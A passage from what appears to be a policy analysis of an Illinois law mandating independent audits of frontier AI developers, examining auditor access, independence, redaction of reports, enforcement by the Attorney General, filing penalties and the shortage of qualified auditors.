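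The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can make auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for an auditor to compare documents she read at different times. The bill doesn't mention interviews with staff. Its whistleblower rules protect safety employees who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but they don't list the auditor. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, an employee might want that protection before speaking to an auditor.

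The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, many auditors reported false readings. Illinois does not require anyone to repeat part of an audit, so no one may ever catch an auditor who is too lenient. The developer can also drop an auditor after a critical report and hire another the next year.

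State officials might not see everything the auditor wrote, because the company sends them a redacted copy and can still redact trade secrets and security details if they ask to see the report. California's SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full report on request. Illinois does require companies to describe and justify their redactions where they can. A new bill should also let at least a few officials check those justifications by reading the full report in a secure room.

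The auditor must describe any serious departure from the company's framework and recommend improvements. The company must publish these findings, but it does not have to respond to them or fix anything by a set date. The Attorney General can sue if the company breaks its framework, which gives the findings some force. However, the company could rewrite the framework to permit what it was already doing, if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. A better rule would keep the old commitment in force until an auditor had reviewed the change.

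The law's strongest part is its funding. Large developers share the state's cost of administering it, including any shortfall from earlier years, so a budget cut is less likely to end that work. But only the Attorney General can sue over a missing audit, and the fees developers pay may not cover that office's legal costs. A company with a large legal budget could make even a simple case slow and expensive.

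Illinois could also use its filing rule to pressure companies that miss an audit. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every year. The bill doesn't require proof of an audit with the statement. If it did, missing an audit would automatically make it unlawful for the developer to keep operating, just as missing an inspection makes it unlawful to fly an aircraft. But the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, and switching off a widely used model could harm customers who weren't responsible for the lapse. A daily fine that rose each month would be safer.

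### Limits of the comparison with older inspections

Some problems are easier to solve because there are few frontier developers. New York City doesn't know which employers use covered software, but Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that have filed statements. Anyone can compare that list with the published audits to see which developers don't have one. A company near the threshold could still claim that it used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, but there will be few such cases to check.

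Having so few companies to audit also makes the results harder to interpret. If the law covers eight companies, one late audit lowers coverage from 100 to 87.5 percent, and a single unusual company can change every average. Gujarat's experiment compared hundreds of factories, but a state would learn little from dividing eight AI companies into two groups and comparing them. It may have to judge its auditors by repeating their work.

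AI systems also change faster than mines or nursing homes. A company could release a model in March and replace it in September, before the yearly auditor arrived. The auditor could still read the records, but too late to prevent any harm. California's proposal for testing throughout development would work better here than a yearly visit, although it would need many more evaluators.

Finding qualified auditors will be hard because the work requires a wide range of skills. The guidelines O'Shaughnessy wrote with colleagues call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and for auditors to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology. AI companies want to hire many of the same people and can usually pay them more. A state that requires audits before enough people can do them may get superficial audits. But if it waits for enough auditors, few people will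 have a reason to train. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and requiring audits, which is less time than a new US mine or food inspector needs to train.
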